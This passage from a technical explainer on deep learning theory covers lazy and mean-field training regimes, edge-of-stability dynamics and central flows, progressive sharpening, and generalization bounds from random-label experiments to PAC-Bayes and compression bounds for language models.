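- With α = 100, they end at a = 1.00005 and b = 0.01, and a² + b² rises from 1 to only 1.0002.

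The kernel is α²(a² + b²), so it more than doubles in the first case and is practically constant in the second. Both networks fit the target perfectly.

Simon and colleagues reproduced one of the 2019 experiments, in which a student network with 200 ReLUs learns to match a teacher network with three. When the output scale α was 0.1, the student's weights grew and clustered around the teacher's three directions. When α was 30, the weights hardly moved, although the loss still fell. Whether training is lazy therefore depends on how the output is scaled, and widening the network makes it lazy only under some scalings.

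### The mean-field limit

Dividing the sum over hidden units by m instead of √m gives a different infinite-width limit, called the mean-field limit:

f(x) = (1/m) Σₖ σ(wₖ·x)

Each unit now affects the output so little that its weights have to change by an amount that does not shrink with m, so the features change during training. As m grows, the effect of any individual unit vanishes, and it is enough to track the distribution ρ of the units' weights. The output is the average of σ(w·x) over ρ. This average is linear in ρ, so the squared loss is convex in ρ even though it isn't convex in the weights.

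Convexity in ρ does not guarantee that gradient descent finds a global minimum, because gradient descent moves units and cannot remove them from one place and add them in another. Chizat and Bach proved in 2018 that, under suitable conditions, if training an infinitely wide network converges, it converges to a global minimum. One condition is, roughly, that the initial units point in every direction. If the loss could still fall, units pointing in some direction would help to lower it, and an infinitely wide network already has units there. A finite network may not, so the spurious minima described in the previous section can remain.

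The theorem assumes infinitely many units and doesn't bound the training time. The obvious way to extend it to finite networks fails for long runs because the error bound grows too quickly. A random sample of m units starts with a squared error of about 1/m relative to the infinite network, but the standard bound on this error grows as e^(ct), where t is training time and c is some constant. If c = 1, the bound is about 22,000 times its initial value at t = 10 and 485 million times at t = 20.

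*Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time* (2025) bounded the gap between finite and infinite networks over longer training runs for some targets, such as functions that depend on a single direction in the input. Glasgow and Bruna (2026), in *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks*, then removed the time limit. Their main condition is that the infinite network's loss falls faster than t^(−2). The rate at which the gap can grow depends on the square root of the remaining loss, so its total growth is finite when the loss falls that fast. A network with one hidden layer can then reach a loss of ε with a number of units, examples and steps that is polynomial in d/ε, where d is the number of inputs. Glasgow and Bruna don't prove that the loss falls this fast in general, but it did in many of their experiments on artificial tasks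 with smooth enough targets.

### How the scaling selects the regime

Dividing by √m and dividing by m have different effects because the units' contributions add up differently at the start and during training. At the start their signs are random, so m contributions of size 1 add up to about √m. Training changes them in a coordinated way, so m changes of size s add up to m × s. Dividing by √m gives an initial output of normal size, but a coordinated change in each unit can be no larger than about 1/√m without making the output very large. Dividing by m makes the initial output almost zero and lets each unit change by about 1.

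Deep networks need initial weights and learning rates that are scaled consistently across layers. The maximal update parameterisation (µP), which Yang and Hu described in 2021, sets them so that every layer's features change noticeably during training, however wide the network is. Because training then behaves similarly at different widths, people can tune the learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a large one. Many practical networks use the standard scaling, whose infinite-width limit is the kernel regime when learning rates are small enough. These networks can still learn features because their width is finite.

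### Finite networks outside the kernel regime

Tsipory and colleagues prove convergence for finite deep networks without requiring the weights to stay near their starting values. They add random noise and weight decay to gradient descent with infinitesimal steps. Their key inequality, inspired by the second law of thermodynamics, limits how much more likely any event can become during training than it was at the start. Random initial weights almost never give a kernel with a tiny smallest eigenvalue, so such a kernel remains unlikely throughout training.

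This approach needs more width than the best earlier proofs, about n² for one hidden layer and n³ for deep networks, and it covers smooth nonlinear functions but not ReLUs. The noise also keeps the expected loss above a floor, though if the noise is later switched off, a network with one hidden layer can reach zero loss, with high probability in some settings. In an experiment, the slopes ∇f turned well away from their initial directions, so training was not lazy. The proof does not show that the new features were better than the old ones.

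Wang (2026), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures*, covers many architectures, including deep transformers, and finite learning rates. Wang proves that gradient descent comes close to a point where the slope is zero from almost every starting point, and that every such point is a global minimum, except on a set of weights with zero volume. That set could include a bad minimum, because a single point has zero volume. In the two-weight network, for example, the only zero-slope point that isn't a global minimum is the saddle at the origin, which has zero volume.

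## Why does training survive steps that theory calls too large?

The Polyak–Łojasiewicz argument in the previous section allows a learning rate η of at most 1/β, where β limits how fast the gradient can change. The textbook limit for any smooth loss is 2/β. Gradient descent on practical networks usually reaches this limit, crosses it repeatedly, and still ends at a low loss.

### The descent condition

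Suppose the curvature of the loss never exceeds β. One step of gradient descent then satisfies

L(w − η∇L(w)) ≤ L(w) − η(1 − ηβ/2)‖∇L(w)‖²

If η is below 2/β, the bracket is positive and every step lowers the loss until the gradient is zero.

Gradient descent on a parabola shows what goes wrong when steps are too large. The slope of ½Sx² is Sx, so each step with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηS. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with a curvature of S = 20. With η = 0.09 the factor is −0.8, so x changes sign at every step but shrinks to 11% of its starting size in ten steps. With η = 0.11 the factor is −1.2, and the size of x grows sixfold in ten steps. On a quadratic surface with many weights, the same calculation applies separately along each eigenvector of the Hessian, so gradient descent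 is stable only if the largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, is below 2/η.

In the two-weight network with loss ½(ab − 1)², the Hessian at a minimum has eigenvalues 0 and a² + b². The larger eigenvalue, the sharpness, is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1), although both settings compute the same function. With a learning rate of 0.1, the sharpness limit is 20, so gradient descent can settle at (1, 1) but not at (10, 0.1). If training starts at (10, 0.11), close to the sharp minimum, the loss rises from 0.005 to more than 2,000 in three steps, and the weights diverge.

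### Sharpness rises to the limit and stays there

Training can keep lowering the loss even after the sharpness reaches 2/η. Cohen, Kaur and their co-authors showed this by measuring the sharpness during full-batch training, in which every step uses the gradient over all the training examples. One of their networks had two hidden layers of 200 units and learned from 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. At a learning rate of 0.01, the limit of 2/η was 200. The sharpness climbed to 200, and the weights then began to oscillate along the sharpest direction with growing swings. After about 215 steps the loss spiked, but training didn't diverge, and the loss kept falling unevenly while the sharpness stayed at 200 or just above it.

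The team found the same pattern in many architectures and tasks, and named it the edge of stability. They call the initial rise in sharpness progressive sharpening. To test whether the learning rate was limiting the sharpness, they trained with η = 2/200 until the sharpness levelled off, then cut η to 2/300. The sharpness immediately rose again and stopped at the new limit.

Smaller steps can avoid the edge, but they slow training. In one comparison, training took 3,700 steps with a learning rate small enough to stay below the limit and 1,000 steps with a larger one. When VGG, a convolutional network, was trained on CIFAR-10 with nearly infinitesimal steps, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6, so staying below the limit throughout would require a learning rate under 0.0009.

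In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024), Cohen, Damian and colleagues follow the cycle in a vision transformer trained on part of CIFAR-10 with η = 0.01. Its sharpness reached 200 around step 2,900. The weights swung farther and farther along the sharpest direction until the loss rose. The sharpness then dropped quickly below 200, and the swings shrank and the loss came back down before the sharpness started to climb again. By about step 3,600 the second-largest curvature had also reached 200, and the weights oscillated in two directions at once.

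### Why the oscillation corrects itself

Damian, Nichani and Lee explained the sudden drop in sharpness in 2023. The 2/η limit comes from a quadratic approximation, which treats curvature as constant. In a network the curvature varies from place to place, and the next term in the Taylor expansion captures this. If the weights are a distance x from a central point w̄ along the sharpest direction u, the gradient is approximately

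∇L(w̄ + xu) ≈ ∇L(w̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S

The middle term changes sign with x and produces the oscillation. The last term contains ∇S, which points in the direction in which the sharpness increases fastest. Since x² is positive on both sides of the valley, every step moves the weights by −½ηx²∇S, towards lower sharpness. The effect is negligible for small swings and strong for large ones, which is why the sharpness drops suddenly.

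Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, set out the cycle as a pair of equations. Let y be the sharpness minus 2/η, let p be the rate at which ordinary descent raises the sharpness, and let q be ‖∇S‖². Each step then changes x and y as follows:

x ← −(1 + ηy)x

y ← y + η(p − ½qx²)

While x is small, y rises steadily. Once y is positive, x grows. When x² exceeds 2p/q, y starts to fall, and once y is negative, x shrinks. Researchers call this feedback self-stabilisation. Damian and his co-authors proved that, for a limited number of steps, gradient descent stays near a path along which the loss falls and the sharpness stays at or below 2/η. Their proof assumes that only one eigenvalue is near 2/η and, roughly, that ordinary descent tends to raise the sharpness.

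The two-weight network also recovers if it starts only moderately above the limit. Suppose η is again 0.1 and the weights start at (5, 0.21), near a minimum with sharpness 25. The error r = ab − 1 flips sign at every step and at first grows by about half each time, so the loss rises from 0.001 to 8.4 by step 12. But each step also multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²r², regardless of the sign of r. The large swings therefore bring a and b closer together in size, where the minima are flatter. By step 17 the loss is back to 0.003, and the weights settle near (3.57, 0.28), where the sharpness is 12.8. The sharpness doesn't rise back to the limit of 20 because nothing in this small problem raises it once the network fits its target.

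In the talk *How Does Gradient Descent Work?*, Cohen (2026) concluded that gradient descent converges because it keeps the curvature small, rather than because the curvature was already small. This does not establish whether small curvature also improves prediction.

### Averaging out the swings

When several directions oscillate at once, the motion is often chaotic and hard to follow step by step. Cohen, Damian and their co-authors instead describe the average path, which they call the central flow. Averaging the gradient formula above removes the term in x, because the swings to either side cancel, but it leaves the term in x². With σ² for the average of x², the path obeys

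dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

Requiring the sharpness to stay at 2/η gives σ² = 2p/q. This is equivalent to removing the part of the gradient that would raise the sharpness. When the sharpness is below 2/η, σ² is zero and the central flow is gradient descent with infinitesimal steps. If several eigenvalues have reached 2/η, a matrix of variances and covariances replaces σ².

The central flow predicts the path of the weights, the size of the swings and the smoothed training loss. The smoothed loss is the loss on the central path plus σ²/η, because swings with variance σ² across a valley of curvature 2/η add ½·(2/η)·σ² on average. The loss on the central path never rises, so temporary increases in the measured loss come from the swings. In tests on several architectures, including the vision transformer, these predictions closely matched full-batch training, while the path without the sharpness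 term drifted away. The flow also separates two effects of a larger learning rate, which speeds up training but restricts it to flatter parts of the weight space.

The derivation is informal. It doesn't define the time average precisely, it drops higher-order terms, and it relies on experiments to show that the sharpness stays at 2/η. The predictions become less accurate at large learning rates and after big spikes in the loss. Errors also seem more common with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, than with squared error.

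Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, derives the central flow as a limit when the loss is g + εh, where g is a valley with a flat floor, h is a gentle slope along it, and ε is small. The weights flip from side to side at every step, the self-stabilising cycle takes around 1/√ε steps, and the drift along the valley takes around 1/ε steps. With ε = 0.0001, these timescales are 1, 100 and 10,000 steps. Berthier expands the motion in powers of √ε and matches terms to obtain the central flow as the leading term.

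This calculation follows systematic rules but does not prove that the expansion converges. Berthier calls the results conjectures with strong supporting evidence. The calculation must also assume that the limiting path stays at or below 2/η, and Berthier notes that this assumption fails for some artificially constructed losses.

### What theorists have proved

Rigorous convergence proofs exist for small, special losses. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, constructed a simple function on which training passes through the edge of stability and ends with sharpness just below 2/η. Gan (2026), in *Product-Stability*, covers a broader class. The loss has the form l(ab), like the two-weight network, and l must satisfy

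3(l‴)² − l″l⁗ > 0

at its minimum, where the marks count derivatives. A negative fourth derivative helps because the curvature is then highest at the minimum itself, so wide swings reach gentler slopes. If training starts close to a minimum whose sharpness is slightly above the limit, and the learning rate is small enough, Gan proves that it converges. If the starting sharpness is far enough above the limit, the final sharpness is below 2/η by an amount roughly proportional to η. Binary cross-entropy meets the condition. For the squared error ½(ab − 1)² the expression is exactly zero, so the theorem doesn't cover the example above, which ended far below the limit.

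Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, argues from an exact formula that holds for any twice-differentiable loss. If a step has length ‖d‖ and c is a weighted average of the curvature along it, the loss changes by

−(‖d‖²/2)(2/η − c)

Adding up the changes in loss from every step gives the total change, which is limited because the loss can't fall below its minimum. If the weights keep moving, so that the sum of ‖d‖² grows without bound while the loss stays bounded, the average of the curvature c, weighted by ‖d‖², must approach 2/η. This explains why 2/η appears in so many different networks. But if the steps shrink fast enough, as they do when training settles in a flat minimum, the sum stays finite and the curvature need not approach 2/η.

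### Noise, momentum and Adam

Most practical training uses small random batches, and the sharpness then levels off below 2/η, at lower values for smaller batches. Liao and colleagues explain this by adding noise to the equations for x and y. Random kicks with variance s² along the sharpest direction keep the weights swinging even when the valley is gentle enough to be stable. The swings hold the sharpness down, so it settles below the limit by about

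ηqs²/(4p)

Doubling the batch size roughly halves s², so it should also halve the gap. Measurements on three kinds of network trained on CIFAR-10 agreed with the formula. Andreyev and Beneventano had earlier found that a different quantity, batch sharpness, does level off at 2/η under SGD. Batch sharpness is the average curvature of a batch's own loss along that batch's gradient.

Momentum changes the limit on sharpness. Cohen, Kaur and their co-authors calculated that, at the common momentum setting of 0.9, the limit is 3.8/η for standard momentum and about 1.36/η for Nesterov's variant. In their experiments, the sharpness rose to the corresponding limit and stayed there.

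Adam divides each weight's step by a number based on that weight's recent gradients, and its stability depends on the Hessian rescaled by the same divisors. *Adam at the Edge of Stability* (Fong and Yang, 2026) describes a feedback loop that gradient descent lacks. If the steps are too large, the weights overshoot and the gradients grow, which increases the divisors and shortens the steps. If the steps are small, the gradients shrink, which reduces the divisors and lengthens the steps. Adam can therefore reach the edge of stability even on a parabola, whose curvature never changes.

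Fong and Yang proved versions of this for quadratic losses with momentum, and for more general losses without it. They also found that the rescaled sharpness can stay well above its limit, because the gradient may have only a small component in the sharpest direction. The curvature along Adam's update direction stayed much closer to the limit, in networks up to the size of GPT-2 medium, a language model from 2019. Near the edge, successive gradients often pointed in almost opposite directions.

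Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, derived central flows for momentum, Adam and AdamW that tracked the optimisers on several networks. Islamov, Crawshaw and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Operates at the Edge of Stability*, found the same edge-of-stability behaviour in methods that use only the signs of the gradients and in a spectral method related to the recent optimiser Muon. Each method needs its own measure of sharpness. In one experiment with a sign-based method, the ordinary sharpness stayed well below 2/η, while the measure adapted to the method levelled off near it.

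### A river in a valley

Theorists often picture a language model's loss surface as a steep valley with a river along the bottom. Wen, Li and colleagues (2024) proposed this picture in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* to explain why the loss drops suddenly when a high learning rate is lowered. Schaipp and colleagues matched this drop with a formula from convex theory. Until the drop, the loss is higher than under a schedule that lowers the rate gradually, but it often ends up lower.

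Wen and colleagues split the loss into a river part, which falls as the weights move downstream, and a hill part, which measures how far up the banks they are. In a straight valley with a constant downstream slope and random noise across it, a tenfold higher learning rate moves the weights ten times as far downstream per step. It also makes the hill part about ten times larger, as long as the rate is well below the stability limit. Lowering the rate at the end removes most of the hill part, which produces the sudden drop in loss, without undoing the downstream progress.

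The valley shape is a conjecture about language models, supported by measurements. The loss dips and rises again along a straight line between two sets of weights saved during the high-rate phase, as it would between opposite banks. It falls steadily between weights saved during the final phase. Wen and colleagues suggest that predictable words form the river and uncertain words form the banks, and showed this in a toy model that predicts each word from the one before. *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay* (2026) reports a similar valley outside transformers. It also reports that the sharpness rises as the learning rate falls, as expected if the high rate had been holding it down.

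Experiments described in *AMUSE* (2026) support the idea that progress comes from movement along the river rather than between its banks. Training fails to reduce the loss when it keeps only the part of each update that lies along the sharpest directions, but succeeds when it keeps only the rest. According to *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape* (2026), when the river is very flat and turns slowly, momentum helps mainly by allowing a larger learning rate.

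### Why does the sharpness rise in the first place?

Self-stabilisation explains why the sharpness stops rising at 2/η, but not why it rises that far. Simon and colleagues note that nobody has a quantitative explanation of this rise, called progressive sharpening, for practical networks. This is the largest gap in the account, because Cohen regards progressive sharpening as the distinctive property of deep learning and self-stabilisation as a general property of gradient descent.

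In the two-weight network, weights that start small must grow to fit the target, and sharpness rises because larger weights make the output more sensitive to changes in each of them. If the target is f(x) = cx, with c positive, the weights must satisfy ab = c, so a² + b² is at least 2c. With c = 11 and η = 0.1, every solution has a sharpness of at least 22, above the limit of 20, so gradient descent can't settle at any of them.

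*Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (Yoo, Song and Yun, 2025) extends this reasoning to linear networks with many inputs and one unit per layer. It defines a data set's difficulty as the squared distance the weights of a plain linear model must move to fit it. For two-layer networks of this kind with balanced layers, the paper's bounds on the final sharpness depend on this difficulty, which increases with the number of examples. The measure also helped to predict how much sharpness rises in larger nonlinear networks. In experiments, sharpness rises more with more data, more layers and larger batches.

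*Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) describes two other explanations for the rise in sharpness. One attributes it to growing weights in the output layer. In the other, the network's output must become more sensitive to its input before the loss can fall. Proofs that the sharpness rises cover only restricted cases. *Analyzing Sharpness along GD Trajectory* (2022) proves that it rises in two-layer linear networks under extra assumptions. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) proves that, for specially chosen starting weights, the sharpness of a tiny classifier rises at every step until it exceeds 2/η.

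The rise in sharpness isn't universal either. In the kernel regime the Hessian barely changes, so an infinitely wide network shows no progressive sharpening. With cross-entropy, the sharpness usually drops near the end of training, as the network's predictions become more confident. In *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained three architectures on CIFAR-10 with large batches, using ten optimisers and a wide range of learning rates. At the lowest rates, which moved the weights only a short way in 200,000 steps, the sharpness fell. At intermediate rates it fell and then rose. After rescaling the learning rates, the sharpness curves for different optimisers almost coincided until they neared the edge of stability, but the curves differed between architectures. The network and its task, rather than the optimiser, therefore seem to cause the rise.

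## Why does a network that can memorise anything still predict well?

Gradient descent reaches a low training loss on practical networks, but a network could achieve that just by memorising the examples. A 2016 experiment showed that ordinary image networks can memorise random labels, which ruled out the standard explanation of why they predict well.

### The random-label experiment

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced the label of every training image with a random one and then trained standard networks as usual. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, they used small versions of the convolutional networks Inception and AlexNet (the usual name for SuperVision's design), as well as plain networks with one or three hidden layers of 512 units. These networks had 1.2 to 1.7 million weights. On ImageNet they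 used the full-size Inception V3.

The table shows the percentage of images classified correctly. Regularisation here means weight decay and augmented images, and on ImageNet it also includes randomly switching off units. The plain networks had only weight decay, and the random-label runs used no regularisation.

| Network | Test, true labels, regularised | Test, true labels, unregularised | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
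|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small) | 89.1 | 85.8 | 100 | 9.8 |
| AlexNet (small) | 81.2 | 76.1 | 99.8 | 9.9 |
| Plain, three hidden layers | 53.4 | 52.4 | 100 | 10.5 |
| Plain, one hidden layer | 50.4 | 50.5 | 99.3 | 10.6 |
| Inception V3 on ImageNet | 77.8 | 59.8 | 95.2 | 0.1 |

Random labels have no pattern to learn, so test accuracy was no better than guessing. Yet the networks fitted these labels almost perfectly, with the same learning rates as before and in only a small multiple of the usual time. They also fitted images of pure noise, and began to converge sooner on these than on real photographs with random labels. When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fitted the whole training set, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. They evidently learned the pattern in the correct labels and memorised the random ones.

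A short proof shows that memorising takes few weights. The network first reduces each of n inputs to a single number by computing a weighted sum, using the same d weights for every input. It then has n rectified linear units, each with its breakpoint just below one of these numbers. When the examples are sorted by their numbers, each unit outputs zero on all the examples before its own, so its output weight can correct that example without changing the earlier ones. This takes 2n + d weights, or about 102,000 for the CIFAR-10 images, which is less than a tenth of the number in the smallest of the four networks.

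### The classical argument that fails

Statistical learning theory explains good predictions by limits on what a model can fit. Suppose a network can compute |H| different functions. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n training examples, every one of these functions f satisfies

R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/(2n))

where R is the error rate on new data and R̂ is the error rate on the training examples. Theorists call this uniform convergence, because the guarantee covers all the functions at once.

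If the small Inception network stores each of its 1,649,402 weights in 32 bits, ln|H| is about 36.6 million. With n = 50,000, the square root is about 19, so the theorem guarantees only that the error rate is below 1,900%. Even with one bit per weight, it would guarantee only an error rate below 340%. Both bounds are called vacuous because they are no better than guessing.

For infinite classes of functions, the VC dimension replaces ln|H|. It is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of two labels. Dziugaite and Roy (2017) note in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* that the VC dimension of neural networks is usually at least as large as the number of weights. These bounds are therefore also vacuous when the weights outnumber the examples.

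A bound that covered only the functions gradient descent can reach, rather than all those the network can represent, would not be much tighter. Training on random labels reached functions with no training error and 90% test error, so any bound that covers everything training can reach, whatever the labels, must allow a gap of 90 percentage points. Rademacher complexity, another common measure of capacity, measures how well a class of functions fits coin-flip labels on average, and Zhang and colleagues expect it to be close to its maximum of 1 for such networks.

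Regularisation alone doesn't explain why these networks predict well. Removing it lowered ImageNet accuracy by 18 percentage points, a large drop, but the resulting 59.8% is still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. Inception V3 also fitted 91% of the random labels even when trained with weight decay and randomly switched-off units.

The classical theorems are still true. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that only a class with limited capacity can have a guarantee that covers every possible source of data. A network without that guarantee can still predict well on particular data, such as photographs with correct labels.

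### Interpolation in linear regression

Fitting noisy examples exactly can be harmless even in linear regression. Suppose y = x + noise, where x and the noise each have variance 1, and there are 100 training examples. The model receives x and q junk features, which are random numbers of typical size 0.01 unrelated to y, and learns one weight for each feature. When many settings of the weights fit the examples exactly, gradient descent starting with all weights at zero ends at the one with the smallest sum of squared weights.

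The table shows the average squared error on new data, calculated for inputs drawn from a bell curve, after subtracting the unavoidable error of 1 due to noise. Always predicting zero would give a value of 1 in this table.

| Junk features, q | Fits the training data exactly? | Extra test error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 0.01 |
| 49 | No | 1.02 |
| 89 | No | 10 |
| 99 | Yes | No finite average |
| 200 | Yes | 1.01 |
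| 1,000 | Yes | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | Yes | 0.02 |

As junk features are added, the error on new examples rises until the model can just fit the training data, then falls again. Belkin and colleagues named this pattern double descent in 2019 and found it in neural networks and several other methods. With 99 junk features, the model has 100 weights for 100 examples, so only one setting fits, and some of its weights must usually be huge to match the noise. With 10,000 junk features, the model can spread the noise over thousands of tiny weights. Their contributions add up to exactly the noise in each training label but mostly cancel on a new example, which statisticians call benign overfitting.

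Overfitting is harmless here only if the junk features are small. If their typical size is 1, like that of x, the solution with the smallest weights treats all 10,001 features alike and gives x a weight of only about 0.01. The extra error is then about 1.00, as bad as always predicting zero. In 2020 Bartlett and colleagues worked out when overfitting is benign in linear regression. Roughly, the useful signal must lie in a few strong directions of the data, and the data must have a great many weak directions to absorb the noise.

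Lavie and colleagues describe two other outcomes. In tempered overfitting the predictions are roughly right but noticeably worse, and in catastrophic overfitting they are wrong nearly everywhere. They also fitted curves with sums of polynomials. They had to choose the number of polynomials carefully when there were too few to fit the data exactly, but beyond that point any sufficiently large number worked well.

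These results prove that interpolation can be harmless, but they don't show when it is harmless in a deep network. In the linear example we know the size of every feature in advance, and the same analysis applies to the kernel regime, where the features stay fixed. A network that learns features changes their relative sizes during training, so we can't check the condition beforehand.

The example also shows a problem with bounding the gap between training and test error. With 10,000 junk features, the training error is 0 and the test error is 1.02, so the gap is 1.02 even though the model is close to the best possible. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out more generally that on noisy data, the gap for a model that fits the training data perfectly is never smaller than the noise level, however many examples there are.

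### Bounds that give real numbers

A bound can do better if it depends on the solution that training found as well as on what the network could have learned. PAC-Bayes bounds ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") do this with two probability distributions over the weights. The prior P is fixed before anyone looks at the training data, and the posterior Q is chosen afterwards. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), which measures how much information it takes to get from P to Q. With probability at least 1 − δ,

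kl(ê‖e) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ))/(n − 1)

Here ê is the average training error of networks drawn at random from Q, and e is their average error on new data. The left side compares the two and equals ê ln(ê/e) + (1 − ê) ln((1 − ê)/(1 − e)).

Dziugaite and Roy trained networks to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. They centred P on the random initial weights. They started Q from the trained weights, then used gradient descent on the bound to find how much random noise each weight could tolerate. The divergence was 5,144 for a network with 471,000 weights, with n = 55,000, δ = 0.025 and ê = 0.028. The right side of the bound is (5,144 + 14.6)/54,999 ≈ 0.094, and the largest e that satisfies the inequality is 0.161.

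The error rate was therefore guaranteed to be at most 16.1%, while the measured rate was about 3.4%. For other architectures, the guaranteed maximum was as high as 22%. These were the first non-vacuous bounds for networks with more weights than examples, although they apply to networks with noise added to their weights. A divergence of 5,144 corresponds to about 7,400 bits, far less than the 55,000 bits in the labels. With random labels, the divergence rose to 201,131 and the bound became vacuous, so this measure distinguishes learning from memorising.

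Compression bounds apply the same idea to a single network. A network that can be stored in b bits receives a prior probability of about 2^(−b), and b ln 2 replaces ln|H| in the capacity bound. The bound therefore depends on the network's compressed size rather than its number of weights. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) gave the first such guarantees for ImageNet but called them "far from tight". It considers a hypothetical network with 90% training accuracy and 70% test accuracy, compressed to 30 KiB, about a tenth of the size actually achieved. The formula above would guarantee that this network's error is at most about 36%, close to its actual test error of 30%. At ten times the size, the guaranteed limit would be about 92%.

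The bounds need two changes to apply to language models. A language model's loss has no upper limit, because the model can give the correct token a probability of almost zero, so the bounds apply to a version that mixes in a small amount of uniform guessing. Tokens in a document also depend on each other, so Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, treated whole documents as the examples. For a heavily compressed version of GPT-2 small (124 million weights), which often wrote ungrammatical text, they guaranteed a loss of at most 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for uniform guessing. The ordinary model had a much lower measured loss than the compressed one, 4.35 bits against 10.53, but its bound of 70.76 was vacuous because it was higher than the loss from guessing.

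Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, proved a bound that counts individual tokens rather than documents, which raised the number of examples to 1.2 trillion. This let them apply it to publicly available LLaMA 2 models stored at about 2 bits per weight. The bounds were 4.28 bits per token for the 7-billion-weight model and 6.39 for the 70-billion-weight one, compared with 14.97 for random guessing. The best bound for a model that predicts each token only from the one before was 10.5, though on different text, so the LLaMA 2 bounds reflect more than pairs of neighbouring tokens.

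The larger model has the weaker guarantee because of its size. At 2 bits per weight, it takes 140 billion bits to store, and √(140 billion × ln 2/(2 × 1.2 trillion)) ≈ 0.20. The formula multiplies this by the range of the loss, around 20 bits, so the penalty is about 4 bits per token. The same calculation for the smaller model gives about 1.3 bits per token. The larger model predicts the text better, so the bound ranks the two models in the wrong order. The bound also covers only new continuations of passages already in the data, not new passages.

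*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) gives generalization bounds that improve with model size when the amount of data grows in proportion to the number of weights. Under this scaling, larger models' losses vary less, and the models lose less accuracy when compressed. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extends the method to later training on tasks with checkable answers by compressing only the change in the weights. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) applies a related bound to language models that grade the output of other systems.

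*PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) argues that compressibility alone explains many of the ways networks generalise. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that a compression bound is tight only if some short description happens to fit the data, and that a description's length depends on the chosen code. The bound guarantees that a compressible network will predict well, but it doesn't explain why training on photographs and text produces compressible networks.

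Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, found a different weakness in the 2022 bounds. Most of the guaranteed error came from the compressed network's own training error, which was large and grew with the number of examples. The divergence that measures complexity hardly changed with the number of examples on either MNIST or CIFAR-10. In their view, such a bound may reflect how well the network was compressed more than why the original network works.

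### Can uniform convergence ever explain it?

In 2019 Nagarajan and Kolter argued that uniform convergence can fail even when it covers only the functions that training produces on typical data. In a version of their example with round numbers, each input has a signal equal to its label, +1 or −1, and a million noise coordinates whose squares add up to about 200. A linear classifier learns from 100 examples by adding up the inputs, each multiplied by its label.

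On a new input, the signal contributes 100 to the correct answer and the noise contributes a random amount of about 2 in either direction, so the classifier is practically always right. If we reverse the sign of every noise coordinate in the training set, the signal still contributes 100, but each example's own noise now contributes −200, so the classifier gets all 100 examples wrong. The reversed set is exactly as likely to be drawn as the original. A uniform bound must hold on typical data sets for every classifier that training typically produces. It therefore has to cover this classifier on the reversed set, so it can't guarantee a gap much below 100%, even though the true gap is close to zero.

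Nagarajan and Kolter also found that several published bounds grew as they added training examples, while the test error fell.

The two main replies both came in 2020. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy proposed applying uniform convergence to a simpler stand-in for the trained predictor and separately bounding the difference between the two. Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro suggested comparing only predictors that fit the drawn data set perfectly. The classifier above doesn't fit the reversed set, so the bound for that set would no longer have to cover it. They showed that this works for a linear regression problem much like the one with junk features. The original argument therefore rules out the usual two-sided form of uniform convergence in some cases, but not every argument based on uniform convergence. Neither reply has yet produced an explanation of why practical deep networks predict well.

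### Testing the proposed measures

Many researchers have looked for a quantity that predicts test error, even if it doesn't give a tight guarantee, such as the size of the weights, their distance from the starting point, or the sharpness of the minimum. Large comparisons in 2019 and 2020, led by Jiang and by Dziugaite, trained many networks under different settings and checked whether each measure rose and fell with the gap between training and test error. According to Zhang and Louis, no measure did so under every kind of change in settings.

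Zhang and Louis made small changes to training that barely affected test error. One measure they examined, the path norm, combines the weights along every route from input to output. For a ResNet-50 learning to recognise small pictures of clothing, it was about 100,000 on small training sets and fell as they added examples. Switching the optimiser from SGD with momentum to Adam lowered it to about 0.1, and it no longer changed steadily with the number of examples. Cutting Adam's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 raised it to between 100,000 and a million. A well-regarded PAC-Bayes measure was less sensitive to the optimiser, but its values were nearly the same for three image collections of very different difficulty.

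Zhang and colleagues had already found a similar problem in a linear model trained on handwritten digits. Preprocessing the images cut the test error from 1.2% to 0.6% but raised the norm of the solution from 220 to 390.

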